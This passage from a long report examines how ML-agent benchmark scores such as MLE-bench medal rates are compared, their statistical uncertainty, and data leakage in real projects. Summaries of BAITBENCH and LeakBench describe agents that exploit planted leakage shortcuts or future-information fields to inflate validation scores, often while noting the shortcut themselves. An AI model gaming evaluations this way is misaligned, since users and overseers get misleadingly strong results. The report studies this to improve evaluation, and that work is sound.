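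The submission also lists a result for each competition, but the list does not match MLE-bench Lite. It includes a gold medal in Spaceship Titanic, which is not one of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, and leaves out the New York taxi competition, where Orze won no medal. (warlockee blames a fault in the grader, but OpenAI does not list that fault among its known problems.) On the official 22 competitions, Orze has 19 medals, or 86.4%, from a single run. It won silver in the pizza task, which suggests that it did not use the leak.

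### Questions to ask about a reported score

- Are there results for each competition, and do they cover exactly the official 75 or 22?
- When did the model's training data end, and has anyone tested this model on newer competitions or rewritten descriptions?
- Did the agent have web access or prepared notes? If so, did the developers exclude the tested competitions and any later ones that build on them?
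- Has anyone compared the agent's code with public solutions and read its logs, and can outsiders do the same?
- What is the medal rate without the four leaking tasks?
- What did the grader tell the agent or its scaffold before the final submission, beyond whether the file was valid?
- Who chose the final submission, from how many attempts, and by which score?

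## Comparing scores between agents and with human competitors

Two medal rates may not be comparable even if neither agent had access to the answers. On OpenAI's leaderboard, MARS+ has a medal rate of 62.7% and MLEvolve 61.3%. To judge whether MARS+ is the better agent, a reader needs to know what resources each agent had and how much of the gap could be chance.

### Unequal machines, hours and knowledge

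Because the standard setup is optional, leaderboard entries differ a lot in their resources:

| Agent | Hours | GPU | Outside knowledge | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | 36 | One A100 | Not disclosed | 34.2 |
| R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 12 | One V100 | None listed in *MARS* | 35.1 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 | Two RTX 4090s | Lessons from 407 Kaggle competitions | 56.4 |
| MLEvolve | 12 | One H200 | Prepared list of suitable models | 61.3 |
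| MARS+ | 24 | Two H100s | Web search | 62.7 |

MARS+ won one more medal per run than MLEvolve. It had 48 GPU-hours for each competition, while MLEvolve had 12, on a GPU that is an H100 with more memory. MLEvolve therefore did almost as well with a quarter of the GPU time, which the ranking doesn't show.

Extra time also matters more than it did in 2024, when raising GPT-4o's time limit from 24 to 100 hours added only about three points. PiEvolve, an agent from Fractal AI Research, scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24, in two leaderboard entries that used the same model and type of machine. *ScienceFlow* reports that its agent had won a medal in at least one run in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours, and in 54 by the end. Comparing a 12-hour score directly with a 24-hour score is therefore unfair to the agent with less time.

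Time limits and hardware vary even more among scores published outside the leaderboard. The agents in *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) had six hours and one A10. Chen and colleagues gave their agent up to 48 hours on an A100, and their table also includes results from a 10-hour limit on an H100.

Outside knowledge is harder to compare, because developers describe it in different ways. *MARS* lists the knowledge base for MARS and MARS+ as "None" in its comparison of setups, but according to its appendix, the agent starts each task by searching the web for suitable types of model. The developers presumably counted only stored notes as a knowledge base.

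The best way to avoid these problems is to rerun the competing agents under the same conditions. MARS's developers, at Google, did this with AIDE and AIRA-dojo, giving all three agents Gemini 3 Pro and one A100 for 24 hours. AIDE won medals in 32.4% of attempts, AIRA-dojo in 37.8% and MARS in 56.0%. The model, GPU and time limit can't explain MARS's lead of 18 points over AIRA-dojo. MARS+, which runs two searches in parallel on two H100s, scored 7 points higher than MARS.

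The agents in this test still differed in some ways. MARS could search the web, and in an earlier round with Gemini 2.5 Pro it spent $60.50 on the model for every $39.00 that AIRA-dojo spent. Spending doesn't seem to explain the difference in their scores, though, because a four-hour version of MARS spent only $9.60 for every $39.00 that AIRA-dojo spent and still won more medals (28.4%) than AIRA-dojo did in 24 hours (24.4%). The developers may also have set up their own agent more carefully than the other two.

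Li and colleagues reran Claude Code on the same machines as Praxist and left public leaderboard scores out of their table because those runs took place under different conditions. Readers comparing scores from separate papers can at least check whether the agents had the same hours, hardware, model and outside knowledge. If these differ, a gap of several points may have little to do with the agents' design.

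### What the margin of error covers

The leaderboard gives MARS+ a medal rate of 62.7 ± 0.8%. The ± figure is the standard error, which reflects only how much the three runs differ.

It does not cover the choice of competitions. OpenAI could have picked a different 75 under the same rules, and the agent would probably have won medals in a larger or smaller share of them. If we treat the 75 as a random sample from a large pool of similar competitions, the standard error of a medal rate *p* from one run on *n* competitions is

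√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a medal rate of 60% on 75 competitions, the binomial standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 75), or about 5.7 percentage points. That is seven times the published figure for MARS+. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 71%.

A margin of error calculated from the 75 results is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's team chose the competitions by hand. It also applies only to other competitions of the same kind. How well an agent would handle a hospital's unprepared records is more uncertain, and no formula based on these results can measure that uncertainty.

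Running more seeds does little to reduce this error. The agent in *ScienceFlow* won 158 medals over three runs, all in 54 of the 75 competitions. It won a medal in 158 of its 162 attempts at those 54 and never in the other 21. Because the results are this consistent, the score depends almost entirely on which competitions are in the benchmark. The standard error across seeds is small because it doesn't include the uncertainty from that choice.

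The choice of competitions matters less when two agents attempt the same ones, because an easy set helps both. Suppose that agent A wins 45 medals and agent B wins 48, and that 42 of these are in the same competitions. A then has three medals that B missed, and B has six that A missed. Only these nine competitions are evidence of which agent is better. If the two were equally good, each of the nine would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen about half the time. B's three-medal lead is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better agent.

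The same reasoning gives a useful minimum. Even if B wins every medal that A wins, it needs six more before the difference passes the usual 5% test for statistical significance. That is 8 points on the full benchmark and 27 points on Lite. (This assumes one run of each agent. Repeated runs can show more reliably which agent is better at a given competition.)

This calculation requires each agent's result in every competition, which the leaderboard's grading reports contain but many papers omit. Dong and colleagues used such results to sort agents into groups, starting a new group only when an agent did significantly worse than the best agent in the current one. The top ten agents on MLE-bench fall into only four groups, so most of the differences in rank between neighbours mean little.

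### Comparing scores on Lite

Lite scores are less precise because Lite has only 22 competitions. At a medal rate of 60%, the standard error from the choice of competitions is about 10.4 points, nearly twice as large as on the full set.

*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports a medal rate of 77.3% on Lite, or 17 medals out of 22, for HASTE, an agent that reuses skills from earlier tasks. The paper treats differences of less than 5 points on Lite as noise. This threshold is sensible but too low, because it rules out only a one-medal lead. One medal is worth 4.5 points on Lite and 1.3 on the full benchmark. The score also comes from a campaign in which HASTE built up skills over several phases, and the paper does not yet include an estimate from repeated runs.

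Lite may still be useful for ranking agents. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a subset of tasks can replace a whole benchmark, using eight agent benchmarks that did not include MLE-bench. The best subsets put about 90% of agent pairs in the right order, even when the agents used scaffolds that had not been used to choose the tasks. The subsets were worse at predicting agents' scores on the full benchmark, explaining 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest test but 65% with new scaffolds.

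Lite may be less useful for comparing agents because it consists of the competitions that OpenAI rated least complex, and the strongest agents now win medals in most of them. Ndzomga recommends tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because these best separate strong agents from weak ones.

A Lite score on MLE-bench is a poor substitute for a full score. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 and MARS with Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a medal rate of 68.2% on Lite, but on all 75 competitions R&D-Agent's rate was 35.1% and MARS's was 43.1%.

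### What a yes-or-no medal leaves out

The three Lite competitions where human scores are close together are two practice contests on tabular data, from December 2021 and May 2022, and one on classifying toxic comments. Together they are worth 13.6 points on Lite and 4 on the full benchmark. Orze, the agent that warlockee submitted, won gold in two of them. In the May 2022 contest, it beat the median but won no medal.

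*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more crowded leaderboard. In a Lite competition on finding cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of the 1,221 teams have a perfect AUC of 1.0. An agent that scores 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the entries but gets no medal.

Medals can also hide large differences between agents. Ko and colleagues trained a small model to predict what a program will output without running it, so that an agent can screen its ideas more cheaply. They compared ordinary AIDE with several search methods that use these predictions, including one called Fusion, which combines four candidate programs into a new one. Each method had 51 attempts of eight hours, covering 17 of the Lite competitions three times:

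| | AIDE | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Any medal | 11 | 11 |
| Gold medals | 6 | 3 |
| Attempts without a valid file | 11 | 2 |
| Average share of human entries beaten | 36.9% | 47.2% |

AIDE and Fusion have the same medal rate, and AIDE won twice as many gold medals. But Fusion failed much less often and beat more human entries on average, so most users would prefer it. Gold medals are an especially poor guide here because 17 of the 31 golds won by the six methods in the comparison came from a single competition with only 50 teams, where a top-five score earns gold.

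For these reasons, Ko and colleagues use the share of human entries beaten as their main measure. This measure reflects progress below the medal threshold, but crowded leaderboards also distort it, because a small difference in score can move an agent past many entries. In a competition on converting written English into its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 beats 6% of entries and 0.990 beats 47%.

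### Graded scoring

The graded score that Dong and colleagues tried on MLE-bench is their remedy for a wider problem. They argue that many benchmarks stop separating the best agents because the scoring turns each result into a pass or a fail, even when the tasks are still hard enough. For a Kaggle competition, their formula is

score = min(3, max(0, (*J* − *J*_median) / (*J*_gold − *J*_median)))

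*J* is the agent's result, *J*_median is the median human result and *J*_gold is the gold threshold. Suppose the median AUC is 0.80 and gold requires 0.90. An agent with 0.85 scores 0.5, one with 0.93 scores 1.3, and one with 0.75 scores 0. An invalid file also scores 0. For quantities such as running time, the score uses logarithms instead, so halving the time earns the same credit whether the program started at ten seconds or ten minutes.

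On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, a graded score separates the top ten models into three groups. A pass mark at the median human result puts them all in one group, because nearly half of all runs beat it. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score would separate the newer models, but 89% of the older ones would then score zero on every task.

On MLE-bench, however, medals separate the top agents better than the graded score does. Dong and colleagues calculated an index of how hard it is to tell the first agent from the fifth, where values near 0 mean a clear difference and values near 1 mean noise. The index was 0.10 for medals and 0.73 for the graded score. Removing the extra credit for results above gold lowered the graded score's index only to 0.52.

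The crowded competitions help explain why a graded score can do worse. The formula divides by the gap between the median and the gold threshold. If the median is 0.985 and gold requires 0.987, a rise of 0.002 in AUC adds a full point, as much as a rise of 0.10 in the earlier example. The maximum of 3 limits this effect but doesn't remove it. Dong and colleagues recommend leaving out tasks where the gap is very small. But their MLE-bench analysis covered 74 of the 75 competitions, so it must have included at least two of the three crowded ones from Lite.

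For now, the medal rate is a reasonable main score for comparing strong agents, as long as the raw results are also available. If agents start winning medals in nearly every competition where they can win one, a graded score will become more useful.

### What the human leaderboard can tell us

Agents and the human teams on the leaderboard did not work under the same conditions:

| | Human competitors | Agents on MLE-bench |
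|---|---|---|
| Time | Often weeks or months | Usually 12 to 48 hours |
| Feedback | Public leaderboard scores, typically up to five a day | A check of the file format |
| Tools | Those available at the time | Current software and models |
| Training data | All of it | Usually 90% of it |
| Test data | The original test set | Usually a new test set |
| Winning solutions | Unknown until the end | Public, and possibly in the model's training data |

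Time, feedback and training data favour human competitors, while newer tools and published solutions favour agents. These advantages may not cancel out, and the balance probably differs between competitions. In an old text competition, a model anyone can now download may beat methods the original teams spent weeks developing. An agent that wins a medal this way has done the task well but has not shown more skill than those teams.

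The first agents' results fit this explanation. Chan and colleagues found that the models won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones, where the human teams had more modern tools. The later competitions were also often harder, and the models had probably seen less about them in training, so we can't infer from this pattern how much the tools matter.

Despite the new test sets, Chan and colleagues expect the scores to be comparable with human scores, "especially on average". That expectation is reasonable for a medal rate over 75 competitions, but it gives little support to a claim that an agent beat people at one task.

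Kaggle attracts beginners as well as specialists, so an agent that beats the median entrant may not beat an experienced engineer. A medal is a stricter standard, but it still compares the agent only with the people who chose to enter that contest.

### Grandmasters and the nine people with 75 medals

Chan and colleagues note that a person needs five gold medals to become a Kaggle Grandmaster, while o1-preview won an average of seven on MLE-bench. They caution that some of the 75 competitions never awarded medals, that the data and grading differ from those of the original competitions, and that the agent had newer technology than many of the human entrants.

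Comparing gold counts also ignores the number of attempts. The agent entered 75 competitions to win its seven golds, a success rate of 9.4%. A person can enter only a few serious competitions a year, so a Grandmaster's five golds may represent a much higher success rate. By count alone, Praxist's 49 golds would be almost ten times the number required for Grandmaster. A fairer test would compare the share of competitions in which agents and people won gold, using contests of similar size and difficulty.

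Chan and colleagues also illustrate how demanding a perfect score would be by noting that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The comparison supports their point, because even these nine could choose which contests to enter and could fail in some, while a perfect score on MLE-bench requires a medal in every competition in a fixed set.

Winning 60 medals doesn't show that an agent is better than all but a handful of people. Very few people have that many medals, partly because very few have entered that many competitions. Someone who spent eight weeks on each of the benchmark's 75 competitions, one at a time, would need more than eleven years to finish, while an agent with enough machines can attempt all of them in a day. The agent's speed and lower cost are a real advantage for anyone with many well-prepared prediction problems, but they don't show that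 it would do better than an expert on any one of them.

### What a fair comparison would fix in advance

Developers who want to compare agents fairly should settle these points before the first run:

- which competitions to include, and what to do about the faulty ones;
- the model, machine, time limit and spending limit;
- whether agents may search the web or use prepared notes, and from which competitions;
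- how each agent chooses its final submission without test scores;
- the number of runs, and how to count failed ones;
- the main measure, and the test for deciding whether a difference is larger than chance.

The choice of measure matters because developers could pick whichever one favours their agent. In the comparison of AIDE and Fusion, AIDE scores higher on gold medals, Fusion scores higher on human entries beaten, and the two tie on medal rate.

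A fair comparison with people would need new human results. Experienced engineers and agents would get the same training data, test set, hours and current software, and either both or neither would see leaderboard scores. The organisers would also have to decide whether the engineers may use AI assistants, as many would at work. If they allow assistants, the results would show what an engineer adds to the AI, which is closer to the choice an employer has to make than a comparison between the agent and unaided people.

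One person attempting all 75 MLE-bench competitions for 24 working hours each would need 1,800 hours, about a year of full-time work. A less time-consuming way to compare agents with people is to enter agents in new Kaggle competitions while they are open. The agents and people would then have the same data, deadline and test set, and nobody would have published a winning solution. But each competition gives only one result per agent, so a precise estimate would require dozens of competitions.

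## Data that nobody has prepared

Even in a live Kaggle competition, agents and people start from data the organisers have prepared. Before a competition opens, someone finds the sources and joins them, decides what one row of the table stands for, works out the correct answer for each row, removes duplicates and errors, and holds back a test set. An organisation that wants to use its own records has to do all of this itself, and a mistake here can make every later score misleading.

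### Turning raw exports into a table

Suppose a telephone company wants to predict which customers will leave in the next 60 days, so staff can call them with an offer. In July, its IT department exports three files: accounts, invoices and calls to customer service.

The analyst first has to join the files. Service calls are listed by phone number, not account number. The company reissues old phone numbers after six months, so a join on the number alone would attach a former customer's complaints to whoever has the number now. Joins can also multiply rows, so that an account with 12 invoices and 5 calls turns into 60 rows if the analyst joins both files to it directly. It's better to summarise each file first, for example as the number of calls in the past 90 days.

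The analyst next decides whether each row represents a person, a phone line, or an account with several lines. If a family of four moves to a competitor, this choice determines whether the table shows one departure or four. The offer goes to the account holder, so the analyst chooses accounts. Each row also needs a date, because a customer who is content in March may be angry in June. A row therefore describes one account as it stood on the first day of one month, and an account open all year supplies 12 rows.

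None of the files has a column showing which customers left, so the analyst has to create the label (the answer the model learns to predict). On March 1 the company had 100,000 accounts, and 2,500 of them closed within 60 days. But 500 of those belonged to customers who had only changed their tariff, which closes the old account and opens a new one. The other 2,000, or 2% of all accounts, belonged to customers who left. If the analyst counted every closure, a fifth of the customers labeled as having left would be people who stayed, and the model would partly learn to predict tariff changes.

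When the company replaced its billing system, some accounts ended up in the export twice under different account numbers, which makes the duplicates hard to find. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a model can recognise the customer, as with repeated scans of one patient.

The last decision is how to split the rows into training and test sets. The company will use the model on future months, so the test rows should come from later months than the training rows. A random split would put a customer's March row in the training set and the same customer's April row in the test set. There also has to be a gap between the two sets, because nobody knows until April 30 whether a customer with a March 1 row has left. A model trained on rows up to March 1 should be tested on rows from May 1 onward.

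### A field that staff fill in too late

The accounts file also has an undocumented column, `svc_code_2`, which is blank for 98% of customers. Staff use it to record a customer's reason for leaving when they process a cancellation. Because the July export shows each account as it stands in July, the analyst's row for March 1 contains codes that staff entered weeks later.

The code is present for 1,900 of the 2,000 leavers, and for 100 of the 98,000 customers who stayed (they cancelled and then changed their minds). Ranking customers only by whether they have a code already gives an AUC of 0.97. A model that combines the code with everything else does slightly better. Suppose the results for May 1, with the same number of accounts and leavers, look like this:

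| Invented results for May 1 | With the code | Without the code |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Leavers among the 2,000 customers ranked highest | 1,900 | 160 |

The model with the code is useless for the company's purpose. On August 1, almost every customer who is about to leave still has a blank in that column, because they haven't cancelled yet. The model has learned that a blank means the customer will stay, so it predicts that nearly everyone will stay. It may also rank customers worse than the model without the code, since the code left little for it to learn from other data. The model without the code looks weaker but is worth using, because 8% of the customers it ranks as most likely to leave do so, four times the rate among customers picked at random.

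A competition-style score would not reveal the error. The organisers would split the same July export, so the test rows would also contain the code, and the validation, public leaderboard and private leaderboard scores would all be about 0.99. Testing on a later month wouldn't help, because staff had filled in that month's codes too by the time of the export. Entrants who used the code would win the medals, and an agent that correctly dropped it would finish far below bronze.

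To find the error by testing, the company would have to save the accounts file on August 1, make predictions from that copy, and wait 60 days. Organisers can sometimes reproduce such a limit in a test set, as with the delayed figures in the Estonian electricity competition, but only if they already know when each field becomes available.

This kind of example is realistic. Qlik's *Data leakage*, a help page from a company that sells data-analysis software, lists the reason and date of a customer's departure among the fields likely to cause leakage. A column named "churn reason" would be easy to spot, but to understand an undocumented column like `svc_code_2`, someone has to ask the staff who fill it in.

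### Leakage in research

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), the first broad formal treatment of leakage, defines it as introducing information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the model. Whether a field leaks therefore depends on how people will use the prediction. The cancellation code would be legitimate in a model that predicts which former customers might come back.

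To prevent leakage, they recommend recording when each piece of data becomes available and learning only from what would have been available at the time of the prediction. They also describe ways to detect leakage when the modeller had no control over how the data were collected, as is usually the case for a Kaggle competitor or an agent on MLE-bench.

Experts make this mistake too. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed reviews of published research and found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024 their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers across 30 fields. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had such problems. The totals come from fields where someone looked for errors, so they don't measure how common leakage is in science as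 a whole.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three broad types, and the telephone company could commit all of them. It could fail to keep training and test data apart, as with the duplicated accounts. It could use a field that should not be available, as with the cancellation code. Or it could test on the wrong kind of cases, such as only business customers when it plans to call households.

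Kapoor and Narayanan also reran four political science studies of civil war prediction that had reported that complex models beat logistic regression. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did no better in any of the four. They found these errors by going through the code and data, and nobody could have found them from the papers alone.

### Data cascades

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "data cascades" for chains of events in which a data problem causes growing harm later. The team, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who build AI for uses such as cancer detection and landslide warnings, mostly in India, the United States and Nigeria.

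In one case, developers trained eye-disease detection models on noise-free images because these gave better performance. In use, the models failed when small specks of dust got on the images. A test set drawn from the same clean images would not have revealed this weakness. Cleaning the data caused the failure, so a tidier dataset does not always prepare a model better for real use.

Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and chose fields where failures endanger people, so 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general. The interviews are better evidence of how cascades happen. They were usually slow to appear, no standard metric revealed them, and teams repeated expensive work or abandoned projects. Sambasivan and colleagues say most could have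 been avoided with more care over the data early on.

### The claim that preparation is 80% of the work

People who argue that benchmarks like MLE-bench miss most of data science often say that 80% of the work is preparing data. Wickham's *Tidy Data*, a paper on organising datasets, introduces the 80% figure with "it is often said" and cites a 2003 book. A 2014 *New York Times* article put the share at 50 to 80%, based on interviews and expert estimates.

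The most cited survey comes from CrowdFlower, a company that sold data-cleaning services. In its *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016), 60% of about 80 respondents picked cleaning and organising data as the task that took the most time, and 19% picked collecting data. These are shares of respondents, so the 60% includes anyone who spends 30% of the week on cleaning and less on every other task. CrowdFlower (2016) reported the figures this way in a short summary of the survey, but a *Forbes* article treated them as shares of time and added them up. As Guess quotes it on the website Dataversity, the article said that preparation "accounts for about 80% of the work of data scientists".

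Later writers cited this result beside older figures, which makes the evidence look more independent than it is. *Cost of Data Wrangling* (Hellström, 2020), a mailing-list discussion, quotes a report that gives 75% from a 2013 survey, 80% from an MIT study, and 79% from CrowdFlower, again as a share of time.

Survey respondents who were asked directly about their time gave much lower figures. In Kaggle's 2018 survey, respondents spent about 11% of a typical project gathering data and 15% cleaning it, according to the blog post *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (2020). *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds* reports that the software company Anaconda found loading and cleaning took 45% of respondents' time in 2020. In Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science*, which had 3,493 respondents, preparation and cleaning took about 38%.

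The surveys therefore suggest that data scientists spend between a quarter and a half of their time preparing data. That range is rough, because respondents estimated their own time and the surveys grouped tasks differently. Kaggle's figure may be lower partly because its users often work with ready-made datasets. The surveys also predate today's agents, which can write much of the cleaning code in minutes.

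Hours are a poor measure of what a benchmark leaves out. Asking a colleague what `svc_code_2` means takes five minutes, and the answer determines whether the telephone company's model works. The blog post makes the related objection that analysts come to understand data by exploring and transforming it. If an agent cleans the data, either someone still has to acquire that understanding or the agent has to use it correctly.

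### Agents and information from the future

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use information that would not yet exist when a hospital needs the prediction. The agents had to plan a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. The main experiment used artificial patient records that included three kinds of information hospitals get only later: complications that developed after admission, procedures, and the length of the stay. Each agent could examine the data with Python before choosing which fields and method to use.

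In one version of the task, the instructions told the agent to maximise AUC and did not mention when the hospital would make the prediction. In another, they added that the prediction happens at admission and that the agent must use no later information. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which the agent chose at least one leaking field:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Prediction time not stated | Prediction time stated |
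|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 | 0 |

A single chat run with Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak under either instruction, so strong models don't always make this mistake. Ten runs is also a small sample, so an agent that leaked in none of them could still have a true leak rate as high as 31%.

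At work, a good analyst who hadn't been told the prediction time would ask when the hospital needs the prediction, or at least state an assumption. The agents that weren't told it used whichever of the columns they were given improved the metric. Arguably they did nothing wrong, and on Kaggle this is usually the right approach. The September results suggest that current agents can follow the rule once someone states it, and that the risk is that nobody will state it.

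The problem does not depend on language models. Bao and colleagues also ran a simple procedure that adds whichever field improves the validation score most, and it selected every leaking field in all ten runs. The search agents that win medals on MLE-bench also select for validation score, across hundreds of programs.

Leaking fields can raise AUC so little that analysts miss them. On real records of 430,731 hospital admissions, they raised AUC by only 0.07 but raised another measure, AUPRC, by 0.38. AUPRC reflects how many of the patients ranked as most at risk actually die, and it is more revealing when deaths are rare, as they were here (2.0%). A jump from 0.72 to 0.99, as at the telephone company, would make most analysts suspicious, but they could easily mistake a gain of 0.07 for the result of good engineering. Switching the target from AUC to AUPRC did not help, because the simple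 procedure still chose all the leaking fields.

Bao and colleagues found a reliable remedy that needs no AI: a program that looks up when each field becomes available and rejects those that come too late. For fields that combine others, it also checks the sources. The program caught the leak in all ten runs, even after the researchers gave the leaking columns harmless names, while a filter using a list of suspicious names caught none. It needs a correct record of when staff fill in each field, which the telephone company did not have. Bao and colleagues based the rules on published guidance for medical prediction models, but independent clinical experts have not yet checked them.

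### Shortcuts that agents recognise and still use

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted different kinds of leakage in artificial tables with 50 numerical columns. Agents tried to improve their score on a public test set and could check it as often as they liked. The researchers then computed the score on a hidden set without the leakage.

In one task, many rows belong to the same source, such as a single user or device. The value to predict is

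*y* = *β*ᵀ*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

The first term is a pattern in the columns *x* that a model can learn and apply to anyone. The second is a fixed amount for the source *e* that does not depend on the columns. An agent can estimate this amount by averaging that source's answers in the training data. This works on the public test set, which contains the same sources, but fails on the hidden set, where all the sources are new.

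In another task, rows in the public test set have near-copies in the training data with the same answer, like the telephone company's duplicated accounts. The remaining task has random labels, so accuracy clearly above 50% comes from fitting the public test set.

Prasad and colleagues ran each of seven agents 180 times and used two language models to judge whether the final program exploited the shortcut. The models judged that it did in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% for repeated sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for random labels. It was higher in datasets with 100 rows (70.7%) than in those with 100,000 (47.9%).

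Half the runs included a rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. The rule lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, which went from 62.2% to 37.8%. Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in their own notes in most of their runs that both judges marked as exploiting a shortcut. A user who reads those notes may find a problem that the score doesn't show.

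Using a source's past answers is sometimes reasonable. If the telephone company wants to forecast how much data its existing customers will use next month, each customer's own average is probably the best place to start, and it is useless only for new customers. Without the rule, the agents had little reason to think that the sources would change, so the 54.0% is better evidence of poor judgement than the 60.2%.

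The warning was much less effective here than stating the prediction time was in Bao and colleagues' September tests. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a specific fact about how people will use the model may be easier to act on than a general warning. Prasad and colleagues' setup also gives agents a stronger incentive to take the shortcut than MLE-bench does, because they can see the public test score throughout the run.

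### Preparing real business data

*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on parts of data preparation that are more routine than handling leakage, such as parsing files, merging tables, cleaning text and calculating business figures. Of its 344 tasks, 102 come from work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and cover areas such as loans and marketing. The researchers created the other 242 from public datasets with the help of a language model, and experts then revised them. On average, a task has 6.4 data files and a reference solution of 114 lines of code.

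The team ran three models in four scaffolds and scored each result from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. The best combination, Kimi K2.5 in OpenAI's Codex, averaged 48.8%, and the worst averaged 31.6%. Of the skills agents used often, they scored lowest on merging and aligning data, working with histograms, and cleaning text. When agents ran out of time or steps on a task, giving them more did not help significantly.

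The tasks from Ant Group were not generally harder than the others. The best agent scored 74.0% on monitoring loan risk and 32.2% on marketing, while its scores on public data ranged from 69.0% on energy to 23.3% on real estate. Several agents failed some marketing tasks because they kept reloading the files, which were often a gigabyte or larger, until they ran out of time.

These scores are probably lower than the best agents could reach now, since the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models rather than the strongest models available in late 2026. They also can't be compared with medal rates, because the scoring is different. But agents can fail these tasks in ways that MLE-bench seldom tests, such as a faulty merge that silently drops customers.

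Even so, experts had rewritten the instructions, checked the data and settled the correct answer for each task. An instruction might specify how to treat missing values. The agent has to prepare the data correctly, but someone else has already made many of the decisions that the telephone company's analyst faced.

### Messy data on Kaggle

Even if many Kaggle datasets are messy, the competition datasets in MLE-bench may not be. Kaggle also hosts files that any user can upload, and nobody has to turn those into a task with a metric and a hidden test set. Sun and colleagues chose public datasets partly for their noisy content and complicated file structures, and took 46 of their 97 datasets from Kaggle, but those 46 were not necessarily competition datasets.

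Competition data have flaws too. Kaufman and colleagues cite disputes over leakage in two data-mining contests in 2010 and 2011. In one, a Kaggle challenge to predict links in an anonymised social network, Narayanan and two colleagues won partly by working out who the users were. Some MLE-bench tasks also leak their answers or contain unreliable values, although Chan and colleagues describe the benchmark's data as clean.

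The reply therefore holds for untidy files, but it is much weaker for the choice of row, label and split, because the organisers made those choices and the agent cannot change them. An agent can even score higher by reproducing the organisers' mistakes. If the telephone company had labelled tariff changes as departures in both the training data and the test set, the top-scoring entry would be whichever predicted tariff changes most accurately.

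## Unclear goals, competing constraints and work after delivery

The telephone company's analyst started with a fairly precise question about which customers would leave in the next 60 days. Managers usually ask for something less precise, such as "reduce the number of customers who leave", and someone has to turn this into a target to predict, a metric for judging the predictions, and limits on the finished system. On Kaggle, the organisers do this before the competition opens. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because a model can predict the wrong target very accurately.

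### From a request to a prediction target

Even the word "leave" is unclear. A customer may close the account, cancel one of four lines, or keep a prepaid line and never use it again. Some customers leave because they have died or moved abroad, and a model that predicts these departures well will score well without helping the company keep anyone. The 60-day window is also a choice. Staff would have too little time to act if it were much shorter, and they would call many people who aren't thinking of leaving yet if it were much longer.

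Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose a target, the variable a model will predict. Textbooks on measurement recommend defining the concept first and then collecting data on it. The data scientists mostly started with the data they had and tried out targets it allowed. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, usable in other settings and able to be built with few resources. If a target failed to meet one of these criteria, they might swap it for another. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, argue that making a goal suitable for data science always changes it subtly, and that this can alter what problem the project is solving.

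Swapping targets is often sensible, since a prediction no better than chance is useless, but it favours whatever is easy to predict. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which a widely used health-care model predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its cost predictions appeared about equally reliable for Black and White patients, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Spending did not reflect need equally in the two groups, so more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the problem.

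Past decisions can also distort a target that looks right. Suppose 40% of customers whose contracts are about to end would leave if the company did nothing. Staff have been offering a discount to 80% of these customers, picked at random, and it persuades half of those who would have left to stay. Only 24% then leave. A model trained on the company's records would rate these customers as less likely to leave than a group that nobody contacted, 30% of whom leave. The company might then stop offering the discount to customers who were staying because of it.

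What the company needs to predict is whether a customer would leave without an offer. If *Y*(0) is that outcome, *Y* the recorded outcome, *X* the customer's recorded features, and *T* is 1 for customers who got the offer and 0 for the rest, then

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

The analyst can train the model using only customers who got no offer. This works if some customers of every kind got no offer and if, among customers with the same features, staff did not base offers on how likely each customer already was to leave.

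Zhang and Coston tested whether language models use this remedy or an equivalent one in three settings where past decisions had affected the outcomes. Each model received a description of the problem, a data dictionary and ten example rows, and wrote code with an explanation. The table shows how often the code predicted the right quantity:

| Models and instructions | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
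|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six earlier models, setting explained | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, setting explained | 100% | 99% | 99% |

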